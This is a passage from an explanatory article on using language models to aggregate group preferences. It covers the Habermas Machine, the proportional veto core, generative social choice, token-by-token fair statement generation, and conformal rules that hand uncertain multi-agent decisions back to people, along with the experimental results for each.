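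The method satisfies monotonicity, the Condorcet principle and independence of clones, but in the simulated votes these properties apply only to the predicted rankings. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the model infers these rankings instead of collecting them from people.

#### Results with people

In 75 groups, a participant acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at including the minority's view.

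People preferred the statements revised in response to criticism to the originals 64–68% of the time. The groups also became less divided. More members ended up on the same side of an issue, which widened the gap between the two sides' shares by about 8 percentage points. The gap did not widen in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in rounds that the human mediator won, so mediation itself may explain the effect more than the machine does.

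The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to the minority, which made up 29% of members on average. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These are averages, so they don't guarantee that the minority in any particular group received that much weight.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's support for the statements. This is a good argument for keeping an explicit count. They also suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, which would add the confirmation step that the simulated votes lack.

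#### Protecting minorities, and a test against a model

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. The paper instead proposes the proportional veto core, which is the set of statements that no group of voters can block. A group T of the n voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − |T|/n of the possible statements. For example, 30 out of 100 voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same 71 out of 100 statements to it.

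The researchers measure how far a statement falls short by raising the threshold to 1 − |T|/n + ε and finding the smallest ε at which no group can block the statement. This ε is the statement's score, and zero is best. They used GPT-5-mini to simulate 100 voters and 100 statements per topic, then showed each method a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements. The table gives average scores for abortion, the topic on which the methods differed most.

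| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule designed for the veto core | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | – |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | – |
| Model writes a statement after seeing the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The veto rule was bound to do well on a measure designed around it, so the model's results are more informative. The model did better than Schulze with mixed voters but slightly worse than a random choice with conservative voters, even though it had their rankings. The researchers had expected models to struggle with groups that lean one way, because developers train them to suit the general population. The model did much better on the other five topics, though, and simulated voters may not behave like real ones. Still, a fixed rule cannot be influenced by the views of people outside the group.

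#### Who should write the options

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions on Habermolt, a platform where users' agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each method's statement with one a model wrote in a single call, and decided which better represented each user.

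| Method | Wins according to GPT | Wins according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze counts | 62% | 93% |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry fit | 57% | 88% |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank, Bradley–Terry fit | 24% | 36% |

Changing who wrote the statements made a much larger difference than changing the counting method, which had little effect. However, the platform's statements had built up over weeks and the others came from a single round, which may explain part of the gap. A single model call with an instruction to be specific produced the statements that were easiest to act on, scoring 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the platform's winners. No users took part in the judging.

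For a group of friends or colleagues, the simplest protection is to let anyone add an option before the vote. The model can suggest more, but it shouldn't be able to remove any.

### Several statements that represent a divided group

A divided group may prefer a short list of statements that reflects its disagreements. *Generative Social Choice*, published in 2025, extends a framework that Sara Fish and colleagues had introduced under the same title. In both versions, code runs the procedure and a language model answers two kinds of query:

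- A *discriminative query* asks how strongly a given person would support a given statement.
- A *generative query* asks for a new statement that as many members of a given group as possible would support. In the 2025 version, the query also sets the level of support and the maximum length.

To join a list limited to B words in total, a statement of c words needs support from at least cn/B of the n people, rounded up. With 80 people and a 160-word limit, a 20-word statement needs 10 supporters. The code first looks for statements with very strong support, adds one when enough people back it, and sets those people aside as represented. It then gradually accepts weaker support until no one is left or it reaches the word limit.

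If the model answers every query perfectly, the list is guaranteed to be proportional in the following sense. If any ten of the 80 people would all support the same 20-word statement at some level, at least one of them supports the statement that represents them at least that much. The space is also proportional, so a view that nine people in ten hold gets about nine tenths of the words.

The 2025 version adapts the guarantee to inaccurate answers. If the discriminative answers are off by up to β points, and the generative query finds a statement with at least a fraction γ of the supporters the best one would have, the guarantee covers only groups at least 1/γ times as large whose members would each gain more than 2β points. The error is doubled because the model may overrate the statement a person got and underrate the one they missed. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the group must have 13 people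 instead of ten, and each must stand to gain more than two points. The researchers prove that no procedure can avoid the 2β loss when the answers are this inaccurate.

They tested the procedure with GPT-4o and compared it with a single prompt that gave GPT-4o everyone's text and asked for a proportional list. Support was scored from 1 to 6. A violation means that a sampled statement revealed a group with a justified complaint.

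| Texts | Procedure: average support / violations | Single prompt: average support / violations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 reviews of a contraceptive, all ratings equally common | 3.42 / 19% | 2.76 / 65% |
| 41 comments on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky | 3.54 / 5% | 3.06 / 13% |

The procedure did better on both, but GPT-4o also estimated the support scores, using a different prompt. The people who wrote the texts never saw the lists, so their own ratings could lead to a different result.

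### Building a statement one token at a time

Blair and Larson object that both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice give the model a new form of agenda control. When a model is told to write something fair to everyone, it decides which parts of people's opinions to stress and which trade-offs to make, and voters can then only choose among the results.

Their method, from October 2025, applies a fairness rule while the statement is being written. Each person has a language model that represents them, for example one prompted with their opinion. Person i's utility for a statement X is the probability that their model πᵢ would write it, token by token:

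uᵢ(X) = ∏ₜ πᵢ(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the token in place t. The code then finds the lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities, and works backwards to the probability of each next token.

This lottery is in what economists call the *ex-ante core*. Suppose a group S makes up a share |S|/n of the people and can distribute that same share of the probability as it likes. No such group could make one of its members better off this way without making another member worse off.

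For example, suppose three people want only statement x and two want only y, and each gets a utility of 1 from the statement they want and 0 from the other. If x is chosen with probability p, the product of their expected utilities is p³(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 3/5. The two people therefore get y 40% of the time, which equals their share of the group, while a rule that always chose x would fail the test.

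A lottery can still select a statement that pleases almost nobody. For groups that want a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the one that maximizes the lowest individual utility, which applies the least-misery rule to text. They report that the statements found this way fitted the worst-off person's opinion better than the Habermas Machine's statements did.

The method reduces the model's agenda control but doesn't remove it. A general language model still proposes the tokens to choose from, and the guarantee covers only the statements those tokens can form. The experiment that checked the core allowed three tokens at each of four steps, or 81 possible statements. The definition of utility is also questionable, because people often agree with things they would never have written. Nobody confirms anything during the process, so if a person's model misrepresents them, the lottery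 is fair to preferences they don't hold.

### Handing uncertain decisions back to people

A fixed rule can also decide when not to decide. In *conformal social choice*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, proposed, several AI agents debate a question and each gives a probability for every answer. The code averages them:

P(y) = Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(y),

where πᵢ(y) is agent i's probability for answer y and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this average satisfies neutrality, monotonicity and a unanimity condition, as well as anonymity if the weights are equal.

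The system keeps every answer whose average probability across the agents reaches a threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it; otherwise, it asks a person. Suppose three agents give answer x probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, and answer y probabilities of 10%, 30% and 30%. The average is 70% for x and about 23% for y. With a threshold of 20%, both answers remain and a person decides, but with a threshold of 30%, only x remains and the system acts on it.

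The code uses practice questions with known answers to set the threshold so that the right answer stays on the list for, say, at least 95% of new questions of the same kind. This rate is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee anything about a single one.

In tests on 4,158 exam questions, three models all agreed on a wrong answer 586 times after four rounds. The method would have passed 81.9% of these cases to a person, along with 31.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top answer averages at least 95%, stopped 79.4% of the wrong cases and 26.8% of the right ones. The method's more complex threshold therefore adds little beyond its formal guarantee and its list of remaining answers.

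Averaging carries over to group choices because it treats people equally whatever the numbers stand for, but the threshold usually doesn't, because setting it requires practice questions with right answers, which most group choices lack. A group can instead agree in advance that the code will return the decision to its members if the top two options are within a certain margin, or if one doubtful ballot could change the winner.

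### Reasons that don't fit on a ballot

A ballot records what people want but not why, and some critics think this misses the point of deciding together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people work things out by reasoning with each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

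This objection is strong against a process that consists only of ballots, but much weaker if the group exchanges reasons before voting, because reasons can change both the options and people's minds. The Habermas Machine provides some evidence for this. When it revised statements without the group's criticism, people ranked the results lower than revisions that used the criticism. In a smaller group, the model can pass on that one kitchen closes at nine or that someone's knee rules out the steep walk, and then let everyone change their ballot. If the ballot uses ratings, people can also show how strongly they feel.

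A single ranking of restaurants still can't express some preferences, such as Ana wanting Thai food when Ben comes and Indian food when he doesn't. The ballot could list every combination of restaurant and guests, but four restaurants and five people who may or may not come already make 4 × 2⁵ = 128 options. A model that read all the messages together could take Ana's condition into account, but the group would then have to trust how it weighed everything else. It is usually easier to have the model ask Ben whether he is coming before it collects the ballots.
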